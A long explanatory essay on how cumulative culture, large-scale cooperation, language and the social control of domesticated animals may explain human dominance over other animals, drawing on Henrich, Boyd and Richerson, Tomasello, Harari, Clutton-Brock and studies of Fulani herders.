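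Most learners end up worse than the expert they copy, typically by the amount *a*. A few do better, through a lucky error or a successful experiment, and more attempts make an exceptionally good one more likely. On average, the best of *N* attempts beats a typical attempt by *b*(0.577 + ln *N*), where *b* measures how much attempts vary. If that is more than *a*, the next generation has a better expert to copy. If it is less, the skill decays even though everyone copies the best person available.

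The skill holds steady when the number of learners, *N*, equals *e* raised to the power (*a*/*b* − 0.577). A fairly simple skill with an *a*/*b* of 5 needs about 83 learners, and a harder one with an *a*/*b* of 8 needs about 1,670. Raising *a*/*b* by one multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. Doubling the population adds only 0.69*b* to the improvement in each generation, so each additional learner adds less as the population grows.

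The model implies that mistakes are useful if people make different ones. If every learner of a craft makes the same mistakes, *b* is small and the craft needs far more learners to survive.

The model assumes that everyone can identify and learn from the best expert. In another version, where some people copy their parents instead, Henrich found that any change is slower, but the number of learners needed stays the same. However, his formula would give no change if everyone copied their parents, so it assumes that children lose no skill on average when they do this. If children made mistakes as often when copying their parents as when copying an expert, the population would have to be larger.

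### Tasmania as a test case

Henrich built the model to explain the history of technology in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Mainlanders across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

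Part of this difference arose because Tasmanians stopped making things. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians had probably used some of them to make warm clothing, which they no longer wore when Europeans met them. Fish bones had disappeared by 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors described Tasmanians as disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer.

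The model can produce this mixture of loss and improvement. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He excludes children, the elderly and one sex, since men and women did different work, which leaves about 800 people learning any one craft. Skills survive in a pool of 800 if their *a*/*b* is below about 7.3, and in a pool of 4,000 if it is below about 8.9. If isolation shrank the pool from 4,000 to 800, a skill with a ratio of 8 would go from slow improvement to slow decay, while one with a ratio of 5 would keep improving.

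Critics have questioned the facts as well as the model. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue through the later layers, but fish bones do not. He also argues that his case does not depend on fishing, because it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never developed it. But failing to invent something is weaker evidence for his model than losing it, and he describes many items on his list as either lost or never present in Tasmania. The bone tools are the clearest documented loss.

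Another objection is that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. Some archaeologists have argued that grease and ochre protected the skin better than clothes in a wet climate, or that hunting seals and seabirds was a better use of time than fishing. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' technology was adequate for their circumstances. Henrich answers by comparing them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place. They fished, sewed skins into robes and leggings, and paddled bark canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north, as the model requires. This makes it hard to believe that a harsh sea climate explains the Tasmanian toolkit, but it is only one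 comparison, and the two places differed in more than population.

People with few tools can also be very skilled. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that a one-piece wooden spear is fairly easy to make but takes great skill and knowledge of the prey to use well. Tasmanian women dived for shellfish in cold water, a risky technique that Henrich has not found among other cold-climate foragers.

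The biggest problem is that nobody has measured *a* or *b* for any of these crafts, so whenever a skill disappears, one can say afterwards that its ratio was too high. Comparing other societies should therefore be a better test than looking at Tasmania alone, but the evidence conflicts. Read argued that differences between hunter-gatherer toolkits depend more on the environment and how people move around it than on population size. Other critics argued in 2016 that models like Henrich's connect population with technology only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

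Defenders replied that these critics had ignored studies linking larger populations to more complex languages and faster innovation. Henrich and Tennie also cite supporting evidence from laboratory experiments, field studies and historical cases. Defenders further argue that *N* counts everyone who learns from a common pool, including people in neighbouring groups, so a small band with many visitors may have a large *N*. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a census of the band would not measure *N*.

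The effect of population size also depends on what makes a skill complex. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* simulated skills whose parts affect one another, so that improving one part may spoil another. With simple skills, populations of 500 did better than populations of 10. With many interacting parts or frequent copying errors, the larger populations still produced better individuals, but they lost their consistent advantage in building up improvements. The best experts no longer stood out enough for learners to find them, and errors broke up good designs before anyone could build on them. If each of 50 steps carries a 1% risk of error, about 40% of copies contain at least one mistake.

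Better evidence of loss comes from the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people who knew most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, no bows and none of the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used to catch fish. According to Boyd and colleagues, the Polar Inuit remembered these tools but could not make them, even though the streams were full of fish and the group was shrinking. They adopted all three at once when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862.

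This shows that needing a tool, and even remembering what it was for, may not be enough to reinvent it within 40 years. It does not test Henrich's equation, which describes gradual decay in a small population rather than the sudden death of experts. Tasmania is consistent with the population model but does not confirm it.

### Groups and individuals building totem poles

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, compared groups with isolated people. They had 300 university students play a computer game for 45 minutes. Players combined up to four items at a time to try to make new ones, which they could use in further combinations. The six starting items allowed 209 combinations, most of them useless. With enough discoveries, a player could make an axe, cut a log and build a virtual totem pole. More elaborate poles scored more points.

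Some students worked alone, while others could see what the rest of their group had made and how. In another version, players saw each other's products but not the recipes. Derex and Boyd also ran the game with computer programs ("bots") that tried combinations at random.

| Players | Average score | Built a totem pole |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated bots | 51 | None |
| Groups of six bots | 99 | 0.004% |
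| Isolated people | 181 | 18% |
| Groups of six people, products only | 654 | 65% |
| Groups of three people, full information | 774 | 70% |
| Six partly connected people, full information | 1,275 | 100% |
| Groups of six people, full information | 1,461 | 87% |

People in fully informed groups of six scored eight times as much as people working alone, and 70% of them did at least as well as the best of the 60 isolated players. Nobody who saw only what others had made, and not how, beat that top isolated player. Seeing how others had made something therefore helped a great deal, even in a game where a recipe was just a list of up to four items.

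However, the groups also had more total search time. Six people playing for 45 minutes search for four and a half hours between them, while an isolated player had only 45 minutes. The experiment shows that sharing lets a group get further than one person in the same time, but not that one person could never get as far, which the strict definition of cumulative culture requires.

Individual reasoning played a larger part than one might expect from the cultural niche hypothesis. Isolated people scored nearly twice as much as whole groups of bots. On their first attempt, the 60 isolated players tried only 20 of the 209 possible combinations between them, because they could guess which items might go together. None of these guesses worked, but the players' success rate rose as they learned what the items did.

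Reasoning and sharing also strengthened each other's effects. Sharing roughly doubled the bots' scores but raised people's scores eightfold. Human reasoning multiplied the scores of isolated players by almost four and those of groups by 15. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the groups' success came from culture. Derex and Boyd add that reasoning may have helped more in their game than it would with a real kayak, because players could use everyday knowledge about axes and trees.

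The partly connected groups did about as well as the fully connected ones, although they shared less. Derex and Boyd suggest that people who cannot see everything the others are doing explore different possibilities, and so have more to offer when they do share. If so, the pattern of contact between people matters as well as their number, and Henrich's *N* leaves that pattern out.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

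In 2019 Maxime Derex and other researchers, including Boyd, tested whether people need to understand a device to improve it. They gave people a wheel with weights that could slide along its spokes and asked them to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. The participants worked in chains, and each saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chains, but people's understanding of what made a wheel fast, tested separately, did not improve.

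*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, concludes that technology can accumulate even when people don't accurately understand why it works, as long as they selectively copy successful solutions. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* compares the wheel with the improving routes of homing pigeons. Its simulated navigators found better routes over successive generations without sophisticated thought or communication.

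The wheel was an unusually favourable case, though. Unlike a hunter testing a new kayak, people testing the wheel had only a few parts to adjust, got a clear result from every trial within seconds, and risked nothing with a bad design.

François Osiurak and colleagues argue that technical reasoning, the ability to think about how objects act on one another, is important for improving technology. They partly repeated the wheel experiment and found that people's understanding did increase along with the wheel's speed. In both experiments the wheel improved as it passed from person to person, but the results conflict on whether people learned any physics along the way. That conflict is hard to resolve without knowing which test of understanding was better.

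Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) interviewed bow makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, about how a bow works. The bow makers understood some of the mechanics but not all of them. Henrich cites this study as evidence that people, "from foragers to nuclear engineers", rely on technologies they do not fully understand. The study supports that claim, but partial understanding is still useful. A bow maker who knows that a thicker bow is harder to draw can rule out many bad changes before cutting any wood.

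### What is left for individual reasoning

Reasoning seems to matter most in deciding what to try. The students ignored nine-tenths of the possible combinations on their first turn, and Reimer saw that a ship's rudder might steady a kayak. Reasoning also helps learners work out steps nobody has shown them and avoid copying features that obviously don't matter, such as a bow's colour. Random variation could in principle replace reasoning, but the bots' results show how slow it might be.

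Reasoning explains much less about why improvements last. Many inventions by wild chimpanzees, such as the moss sponge at Ngogo, fail to spread, and Henrich and Tennie suspect that a lack of individual inventiveness is the smallest obstacle to cumulative culture in chimpanzees. They base this partly on the toddlers scoring about the same as chimpanzees on physical tasks and on Ayumu's memory for numerals, neither of which is strong evidence. But the Polar Inuit had fully human minds and still went without kayaks for 40 years, so poor reasoning cannot be the only reason a group lacks a useful tool.

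Culture's main contribution to human power may have been speed. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's *The cultural evolution of technology* says that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that lack cultural learning. Genetic evolution can produce an elaborate nest that no bird understands, but cultural evolution produces useful tools much faster. West Greenland's hunters went from Reimer's noisy plate to the modern kayak keel in about 50 years, too fast for seals to evolve a defence.

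## Cooperation and language among humans

One hunter can paddle a kayak that took generations to develop, but many of the things that give humans power over other animals require a lot of people to act together. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2015) argues in *Why humans run the world* that humans dominate mainly because only they can "cooperate flexibly in large numbers". Ants and bees cooperate in large numbers but rigidly, while wolves and chimpanzees cooperate flexibly but only with companions they know well. Harari gives individual ability little credit, and would bet on a chimpanzee to outlive him if both were stranded on an island.

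### Shared goals

The psychologist Michael Tomasello traces human cooperation to "shared intentionality", the ability to pursue a goal as "we" rather than as individuals. *Meaning as mentalization* illustrates this with walking. Two strangers heading for the same station have the same goal, but two friends walking there together have a joint one, so if one stops to tie a shoelace, the other waits.

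Tomasello thinks this ability evolved when early humans came to depend on food that nobody could get alone, such as large prey. A hunter who needs partners has a selfish reason to keep them alive. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* compares this to kin selection, in which natural selection favors helping a relative if the relative's benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. For hunting partners, the multiplier is how much the helper's own prospects depend on the partner's. Suppose a hunter loses 1 unit by giving away some meat and the partner gains 4. The hunter benefits overall if more than a quarter of the partner's gain eventually comes back to the hunter. A hunter who needs skilled partners also has a reason to teach novices.

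It is unclear when this happened. *The Role of Ontogeny* suggests that the change began about two million years ago, but *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, which Tomasello co-wrote, finds clear evidence of collaborative foraging only from about 400,000 years ago. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* favors the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's explanation that shared intentionality began with infants who had to win care from several adults. Tomasello has since acknowledged the importance of shared child care. If Hrdy is right, human cooperation began with child care rather than hunting, though it would later have helped humans kill large animals.

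### When chimpanzees cooperate

Chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, and males travelling alone almost never start a chase. Chimpanzees also raid neighbouring communities, and *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* describes basic similarities between these raids and those of human foragers. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* reports an experiment in which chimpanzees that needed a partner opened a door to let one in, choosing whichever of two had worked better with them before.

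Suchak, Eppley and colleagues (2014), in *Ape duos and trios*, gave a group of 11 captive chimpanzees a tray of food that they could reach only if one or two of them removed a barrier while another pulled in the tray. The chimpanzees had no training and chose their own partners, yet they succeeded 3,565 times and became more efficient. According to *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, the chimpanzees preferred to work with close relatives and animals of similar rank. A newly formed group of 15 chimpanzees succeeded less often.

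Chimpanzees can clearly cooperate, but the food in this task dropped in front of each participant, so they did not have to divide it, which is one of the hardest parts of cooperation. The task also needed three animals at most. Kea, a species of New Zealand parrot, have cooperated on a similar task in groups of up to four, so success doesn't require a mind much like a human's.

Chimpanzees may also be less keen to work together. When they could get the same reward alone or with a partner, they chose each option equally often, while children preferred to work with a partner. Those equal choices suggest that chimpanzees don't mind either way, although the review that reports them says chimpanzees would rather get food on their own. Chimpanzees can also adjust to what a partner wants. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun,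 2024), two chimpanzees made rival offers to a third, which could accept only one, and their offers rose over time.

*Shared intentionality* identifies a bigger gap, finding no reliable evidence that two chimpanzees have ever worked out a solution together that neither could have found alone.

### What language adds

People can coordinate a good deal by pointing and miming, but gestures work best between people who know each other and can see what they are discussing. Language lets people plan for situations that have not happened yet. Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, describe how the Yurok of northern California built a weir, a wooden barrier, across the Klamath River each spring to catch salmon. Several hundred men cut the timber and about 70 built the weir. After ten days they took it down so that the remaining salmon could swim upstream.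 It is hard to see how hundreds of people could have agreed on all this with gestures, especially before the salmon arrived.

A group can also use language to improve a plan before anyone risks carrying it out. By about the age of four, children comment on one another's proposals, with remarks such as "that's a good idea!" Words for categories also let a teacher explain how widely a method applies. Someone showing a learner how to gut a flounder can say that the method works for all flatfish, which the learner would have to guess from a silent demonstration.

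Language also makes it easier to divide work in new ways. Ants divide labour without language, but they do not assign one another new jobs for a single occasion. At Head-Smashed-In, a cliff in Alberta where foragers killed bison in large numbers, people had to skin the animals and cut the meat into strips before it spoiled. They also boiled the broken bones for grease, using thousands of stones carried from a riverbed six kilometres away. The archaeologist Jack Brink suggests that they worked rather like an assembly line.

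Finally, language gives people reputations among those who have never met them. People can ask others whether someone is reliable, while a chimpanzee can learn this about a companion only by dealing with it or watching it.

Every known human society has language, so nobody can compare otherwise similar societies with and without it. The case for its importance therefore depends on what cooperative tasks seem to require, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

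### Who lives with whom

In *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011) studied 5,067 people in 32 present-day foraging societies. The average person lived in a band with about 28 adults, most of them genetically unrelated. Either sons or daughters might leave the band they grew up in, and adult brothers and sisters often lived in the same band. Kin selection therefore cannot explain most of the cooperation within these bands.

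People also have many contacts outside their band. Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, interviewed the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania. They asked each person about randomly chosen adults of the same sex, with questions such as whether a given man had ever shared meat with them or whether they had ever watched him make a tool. They used the answers to estimate how often such contacts happened each year, then combined these rates with survival data.

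An Ache man is estimated to hunt with 206 other men in his lifetime and watch 302 make tools. A Hadza man is estimated to hunt with 303 and watch 395. A male chimpanzee in a typical community interacts in any way with only about 21 other adult males.

One reason for the difference is that a typical chimpanzee community has only 11 adult males, while human bands visit one another. Another is that people live longer. Two Ache or Hadza men who reach adulthood together can expect about 27 years before one of them dies, compared with six years for two male chimpanzees. If a man has a 9% chance each year of watching a particular man make a tool, he has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once in 27 years.

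Ritual ties increased contact between people more than kinship did. The Ache, for example, have special names for the person who cut their umbilical cord and the person who washed them as a newborn, and people linked in this way owe each other support. The resulting networks give each person hundreds of possible hunting partners and allies. They also give people more experts to learn from, which makes skills last longer in population models.

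The exact figures are uncertain because the Ache were remembering life about 40 years earlier, before peaceful contact with outsiders, and because two societies cannot represent all foragers. Both had hostile neighbours and no long-distance trade, which may have limited their contacts. But neither defended territories within its own population, which may have made visiting easier. These problems could change the estimates a good deal, but they are unlikely to account for a difference of more than tenfold.

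### Getting hundreds of people to contribute

Boyd and Richerson argue that foragers regularly cooperated in groups much larger than a band. On the island of Mer, in the Torres Strait, people built stone walls that trapped fish when the tide went out. A typical wall was 300 metres long and contained about 150 tonnes of stone. At 35 kilograms a trip, that meant about 4,300 trips from the bush to the coast. The builders had to do most of this work before they got much in return, because fish could escape through an unfinished wall.

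Boyd and Richerson looked for evidence where they expected to find it, and they acknowledge that their cases are not a random sample. The cases show that foragers could cooperate on this scale, but not how often most foragers did.

Cooperation becomes harder to maintain as a group grows. Suppose an hour's work takes 1 unit of effort and produces 5 units of food, which everyone shares equally. In a group of four, each worker gets back 1.25 units, so working is worthwhile. In a group of 100, the worker gets back only 0.05, so each person does better by letting the others work. The group might punish shirkers, but punishing someone also takes effort and may be dangerous. In a battle with 300 fighters, one man who hangs back hardly affects the result, so anyone who confronts him gains little and takes on all the effort and danger himself.

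Small groups can solve this problem through kinship or by refusing to help those who don't help in return. Boyd and Richerson argue that neither method works well among hundreds of unrelated people. In *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation* (2022), Glowacki and Lew-Levy point to other methods, including social norms, exchange relationships and reputation. In *Cooperation in large-scale human societies* (2021), Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann emphasise that people can change the rules so that even self-interested people have a reason to keep cooperating as their society grows.

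The Yurok and two neighbouring peoples had rules of this kind. Every offence, from theft to an insult, had a price that the offender owed to the injured person. An injured person avoided the other party, which disrupted trade and social life, so others pressed both sides to settle through a mediator. Once the offender had paid, even showing a grudge was a new offence. No chief had the power to enforce these rules. The system kept quarrels from growing into feuds, and it is hard to imagine it working without language.

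### The spears of Schöningen

Other human species also hunted in groups. In a mine at Schöningen, in northern Germany, archaeologists found wooden spears among the butchered remains of more than 50 horses. Leder, Lehmann and colleagues identify at least ten spears and seven throwing sticks in *The wooden artifacts from Schöningen's Spear Horizon* (2024). The hunters repeatedly ambushed horses beside a lake and killed whole family groups. Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues conclude in *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior* (2025) that such regular success required close cooperation.

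Earlier researchers had estimated that the spears were 400,000 and later 300,000 years old, but nobody had managed to date the layer that contained them. Hutson and colleagues dated it using fossils of the hard lids that freshwater snails use to close their shells. The amino acids in living animals are almost all of a "left-handed" form, and after death some slowly change into the mirror-image form, so the proportion that has changed indicates a fossil's age. The proportion in the Schöningen lids was similar to that in lids from a Danish site about 200,000 years old, and much lower than that in lids from German sites about 400,000 years old.

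This comparison used only four lids, and it assumes the sites had similar temperatures, because the change happens faster in warmer ground. Tests on horse teeth and tiny crustaceans gave similar results, but Hutson and colleagues consider those methods experimental. The spears lay beneath debris from a later ice sheet, so they must be older than that ice sheet. The best current estimate of their age is about 200,000 years, but it is not precise.

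The new date means the hunters were Neanderthals rather than an earlier species, *Homo heidelbergensis*. It also removes one of the best early examples of group hunting. Boyd and Richerson cite bison bones from Gran Dolina, a Spanish cave, as evidence of communal hunting about 400,000 years ago, but Hutson and colleagues think the cave's complicated history makes separate hunts hard to identify.

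Neanderthals also cooperated and had wooden weapons, so if *Homo sapiens* caused the later losses of large animals in Eurasia, those two things alone cannot explain its advantage over them. *Homo sapiens* may have cooperated in larger groups or improved its weapons faster. The horse bones cannot settle this because they do not show how many hunters took part.

### Why ants do not rule large animals

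Ants are a useful test of whether cooperation in large numbers is enough for dominance. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) combined 489 studies and estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time. They contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, which is more than all wild birds and mammals and about a fifth as much as humans. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On et al., 2023) put the dry weight of ants in the soil at about 20 million tonnes. Roughly half of that would be carbon, so the two estimates are close.

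Ants change their surroundings a great deal. They can dig up as much as 13 tonnes of soil per hectare in a year. Leafcutter ants even farm, carrying pieces of leaf into their nests to grow the fungus they eat. They largely control where this fungus lives and how it spreads, although they also depend on it. But no ants control the numbers or range of deer, wolves or any other large animal.

Ants cooperate less than their total number suggests. They belong to thousands of species and live in separate colonies, many of which fight each other. In a passage from *Sapiens* quoted by Farnam Street, Harari writes that ants and bees cooperate "only with close relatives". Kinship helps prevent shirking, since most workers do not breed and instead help relatives that do. But it also makes it hard for a colony to ally with strangers.

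More importantly, ants are slow to find new ways of working together. Individual insects can learn, as the bumblebees with the two-step box did, but a colony's basic division of labour comes mostly from genetic evolution. Leafcutters cannot decide to farm deer, and if an ant species slowly evolved a way of attacking deer, the deer would have time to evolve a defence. Ants are also too small to lift a fence post alone, and although a large enough team might move one, the ants would still need to understand what a fence is for.

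Ants show that cooperation in large numbers is not enough by itself to give a species power over large animals. Cooperation may still have mattered a great deal for humans, because ants also lack language, cumulative culture and large bodies. We cannot tell which of these differences matters most by comparing ants with humans.

### Harari's explanation

Ants and chimpanzees both fit Harari's claim, since ants do not cooperate flexibly and chimpanzees do not cooperate in large numbers. But humans, the only living species that does both, are also the only one with human language and open-ended culture, so the same comparison could also be used to argue that language or culture was decisive.

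The timing only partly supports Harari's account. He writes that humans 70,000 years ago had less effect on the world than jellyfish, which fits with the Australian extinctions starting about 10,000 years later. But flexible group hunting is much older, as Schöningen shows, so it cannot explain the change by itself. Harari could reply that the change was in cooperation with *strangers*. That may be true, but archaeologists can seldom tell from bones and spears whether hunters knew each other.

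Harari attributes this cooperation to shared fictions, such as gods, nations and money. Two strangers can trade, for instance, because both believe that a dollar bill has value. He also counts legal systems as fictions, so the Yurok rules would qualify. Fictions may help strangers agree on rules, but people also need a reason to follow them, since a shared belief does not remove the temptation to leave the work to others. Yurok offenders had practical reasons to pay, because they and their friends could lose trade and company if a dispute went unsettled.

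Harari also imagines a contest between 1,000 humans and 1,000 chimpanzees, which he says the humans would easily win because chimpanzees cannot cooperate on that scale. He is probably right that the humans would win, but he does not say whether they would have weapons. A victory with spears would not show how much the humans owed to cooperation. Without weapons, they would have to organise well enough to overcome animals that Harari thinks might beat them ten against ten.

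## Controlling domesticated animals through their social instincts

Hunters can work together to kill an animal that none of them could face alone, but farmers must control living animals every day, often with only one or two people present. A bull can easily kill its keeper, and a horse can easily outrun one. Yet people now keep livestock that together weigh about ten times as much as all wild mammals. They control these animals partly through social skill, by getting an animal to treat a person as a rival, a parent or a leader.

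### How Fulani herders control cattle

The Fulani are a West African people, many of whom live by herding cattle. In 1977 Dale Lott and Benjamin Hart, who studied animal behaviour, described how Fulani herders control adult cattle without ropes. Moritz (2008) quotes much of their account in *A Critical Examination of Honor Cultures and Herding Societies in Africa* and reports seeing the same methods in northern Cameroon.

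When a bull threatens a herder, the herder raises a stick, yells and often charges. If the bull does not retreat or show submission, the herder hits it. A stick cannot physically stop an adult bull, but this apparently works because cattle rank one another through threats and fights, and the bull treats the herder as an animal of higher rank. Lott and Hart saw young herders begin the day by walking up to the dominant bull or ox and hitting it several times.

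Cattle learn their rank as calves, when their strength is closer to a person's. Fulani children tie the calves to a rope in camp and release them to suckle. Some calves are as heavy and strong as the boys who handle them, but the boys keep struggling until they win. As the calves grow, they become easier to manage, even though they are stronger. The boys start learning to herd with older relatives at five or six, when they are often afraid of the bulls. By seven to nine, a skilled boy may herd alone.

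The WoDaaBe, a Fulani group in Niger, use a gentler style. Krätli (2008), in *Time to outbreed animal science?*, describes one or two children controlling whole herds by waving a twig. These cattle have never been enclosed, and they follow a herder who walks in front. At the well, herders discipline pushy animals by hitting them only on the horns, which imitates the way cattle clash horns. People also groom the cattle, much as cattle lick one another. A review that Krätli quotes suggests that Fulani herders may succeed because they rely on the animals' own patterns of behaviour.

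Not all of these methods put the herder in the place of a dominant animal. According to *Social roles in cattle*, European cows lick their own offspring more than other animals, and low-ranking cattle lick more than high-ranking ones. So a person who grooms a cow is acting more like its mother or a subordinate. High-ranking animals also seldom walk at the front of a moving herd, where there is more danger, according to Grandin and Deesing's *Genetics and Behavior during Handling, Restraint, and Herding*. A Fulani herder may therefore combine roles that no single cow combines, threatening like a dominant bull, grooming like a mother, and leading from a position that dominant cattle avoid.

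These accounts come from watching herders at work. None compares herds that people only threatened with herds that people only groomed, so they cannot show which method matters most. Krätli's breeding records also come mainly from two herds, of 28 and 66 cattle, whose owners were unusually dedicated.

### Early attachment

The WoDaaBe separate calves from their mothers for a few hours a day, well before weaning. Calves look for other company when their mothers are away, so this is a good time to get them used to people. Women and children groom the calves. Children also play with them, and women later give them extra food. As adults, the cattle are nervous but docile with their own herders, and a stranger would presumably have much less success controlling them. Krätli argues that they need a herder nearby to relax.

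The archaeologist Juliet Clutton-Brock thinks people can tame any mammal if they take it from its mother early enough. But she argues in *The Unnatural World* (1994) that whether it stays tame as an adult depends largely on how social its species is. Wolf pups raised in a human camp could transfer their loyalty to people, while young foxes and jackals would drift away as they matured.

An animal can also form such a bond with livestock of another species. In Argentina, Charles Darwin saw dogs guarding sheep several miles from the nearest person. Each dog's owner had taken it from its mother as a puppy, had a ewe suckle it, given it a bed of wool in the sheep pen, and castrated it. The adult dog went to the house once a day for meat, and the other dogs there attacked and chased it. When it reached its flock and turned to bark at them, they fled. The sheep followed it home each evening. The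 owner controlled a flock by arranging one puppy's upbringing, without training the sheep.

### Animals that lead for people

Shepherds from southern Europe to western Asia have long used one member of the flock to lead the rest. Clutton-Brock summarises the anthropologist Yutaka Tani's research on these flock leaders. The shepherd rears a lamb or kid by hand and teaches it to obey spoken instructions, and the other animals follow it. A shepherd with 200 sheep therefore needs to control only one of them closely.

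The flock's leader may be of either sex but is usually a castrated male. Castration makes males easier to handle and removes their interest in mating, which Clutton-Brock thinks strengthens their ties to other species. Tani describes the leader as a mediator between the shepherd and the flock, and compares him to a eunuch standing between a king and his harem. Clutton-Brock at first found this comparison far-fetched, but changed her mind partly because Sumerian texts from about 2100 BC use the same term for castrated oxen and for castrated boys, the sons of slave women. The shared term suggests that Sumerians saw the two as alike, but it doesn't suggest that they learned to control people by practising on animals, or the reverse.

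Ranchers have used simpler versions of the same method. Australians gather feral cattle using tame "coacher" cattle, and cowboys in the American West kept calm steers to lead their cattle drives. A calm companion also helps people handle a single animal. Horse trainers may keep an experienced horse nearby when they first load a young one into a trailer, and sheep produce less stress hormone when they have company.

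The instinct to follow can also spread panic. According to Grandin and Deesing, cowboys destroyed excitable lead animals because they caused stampedes.

### Driving animals with people and dogs

When animals don't trust a person enough to follow, handlers can drive them by using the flight zone, the space around an animal that it keeps between itself and an approaching person. To make a cow walk forward, a handler steps just inside its flight zone, behind its shoulder. If she stepped in ahead of the shoulder, the cow would back up. To move a herd, she repeatedly steps into the edge of its flight zone and out again. A completely tame animal has no flight zone, so it is easy to touch but harder to drive.

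Herding dogs work from the same positions. Grandin and Deesing cite a proposal that these dogs use part of a wolf's hunting strategy, although people have bred them not to attack the livestock.

A dog can herd sheep in large part because of how sheep respond to each other, although frightening them with a predator is not, strictly speaking, social skill. Each frightened sheep tries to get into the middle of the group, so the flock bunches together and one dog can steer all of it. A dog would be little help with 100 cats, because they would scatter.

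### Which species people can domesticate

If people control animals through social instincts, species with suitable instincts should be easier to domesticate. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton and the geographer Jared Diamond each proposed a list of requirements for domestication. *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* (Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) sets the two lists side by side. The table applies both to plains zebras and cats.

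| Requirement | Proposed by | Plains zebra | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to people | Galton | Yes | Yes |
| Survives neglect | Galton | Yes | Yes |
| Becomes attached to people | Galton | Rarely | Often |
| A few people can manage a large group | Galton | No | No |
| Breeds in captivity | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Lives in groups | Both | Yes | No |
| Cheap to feed | Diamond | Yes | No |
| Grows quickly | Diamond | About as fast as a horse | Yes |
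| Not dangerous | Diamond | No | Yes |
| Does not panic easily | Diamond | No | Varies |

Diamond argues that only about a tenth of what an animal eats becomes part of its body. Ten kilograms of fodder make one kilogram of cow, and ten kilograms of cow would make one kilogram of lion, so farming lions would take ten times as much fodder as farming cattle. He also argues that a species can't be domesticated if it fails even one requirement.

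Cats meet neither the food criterion nor the group-living criterion for domestication, yet they are among the most common domestic animals. Galton admitted that they were an exception, and Clutton-Brock also treats them as one because she defines domestic animals as those whose breeding, territory and food people completely control. Cats live in people's homes but obey few commands. This suggests that group living has more effect on whether people can lead or drive a species than on whether it can live among people. Farmers don't need to lead mink, which are also solitary, because they keep them in cages.

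Plains zebras live much as horses do, often in groups of several females with one stallion, but Dutch and German attempts to domesticate them in Africa failed. Diamond blamed their vicious temper. Steklis and colleagues put more weight on capture myopathy, severe muscle and heart damage that can occur after people chase or handle an animal. Zebras, unlike horses, are prone to this condition.

Steklis and colleagues tested this explanation on 65 species of hoofed mammal. They scored a species zero if it was still wild, one if its domestication had grown out of scavenging or hunting, and two if people had domesticated it deliberately. They looked for traits that predicted the score, allowing for similarities between related species. Species prone to capture myopathy scored lower. Body weight, group living and a varied diet did not significantly predict the score.

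The scoring is questionable. It ranks horses and camels as easier to domesticate than sheep, even though people domesticated them deliberately only after long experience with other animals. It also gives every wild species a zero, whether people tried hard to domesticate it or never tried. Even so, the four traits together explained only about 21% of the variation in scores.

Human choices may partly explain why some animals were never domesticated. Nobody domesticated the bighorn sheep of North America or the Barbary sheep of Egypt, though both are close to the kinds of animal that people domesticated elsewhere. Clutton-Brock looks for the reasons in human ecology and culture rather than in the animals' biology.

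Predators may explain why zebras are harder to control than horses. Steklis and colleagues suggest that zebras kept their extreme reaction to capture because Africa kept most of its large predators, while many of those that hunted horses farther north disappeared. If so, zebras resist control because they lived with lions and human hunters, much as a long history with hominins may have protected large African animals from extinction.

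### Breeding calmer animals

A herder who walks in front of cattle uses an instinct they already have, but people have also changed the animals through breeding. Grandin and Deesing cite estimates of 0.40 to 0.53 for the heritability of temperament in cattle. Heritability is the share of the differences between animals that comes from genetic differences they can pass on. Multiplying it by how far the chosen parents differ from the herd's average roughly predicts how far their offspring will differ from it. If heritability is 0.45 and a farmer breeds only from cattle that score two points calmer than average, the calves should average 0.9 points calmer.

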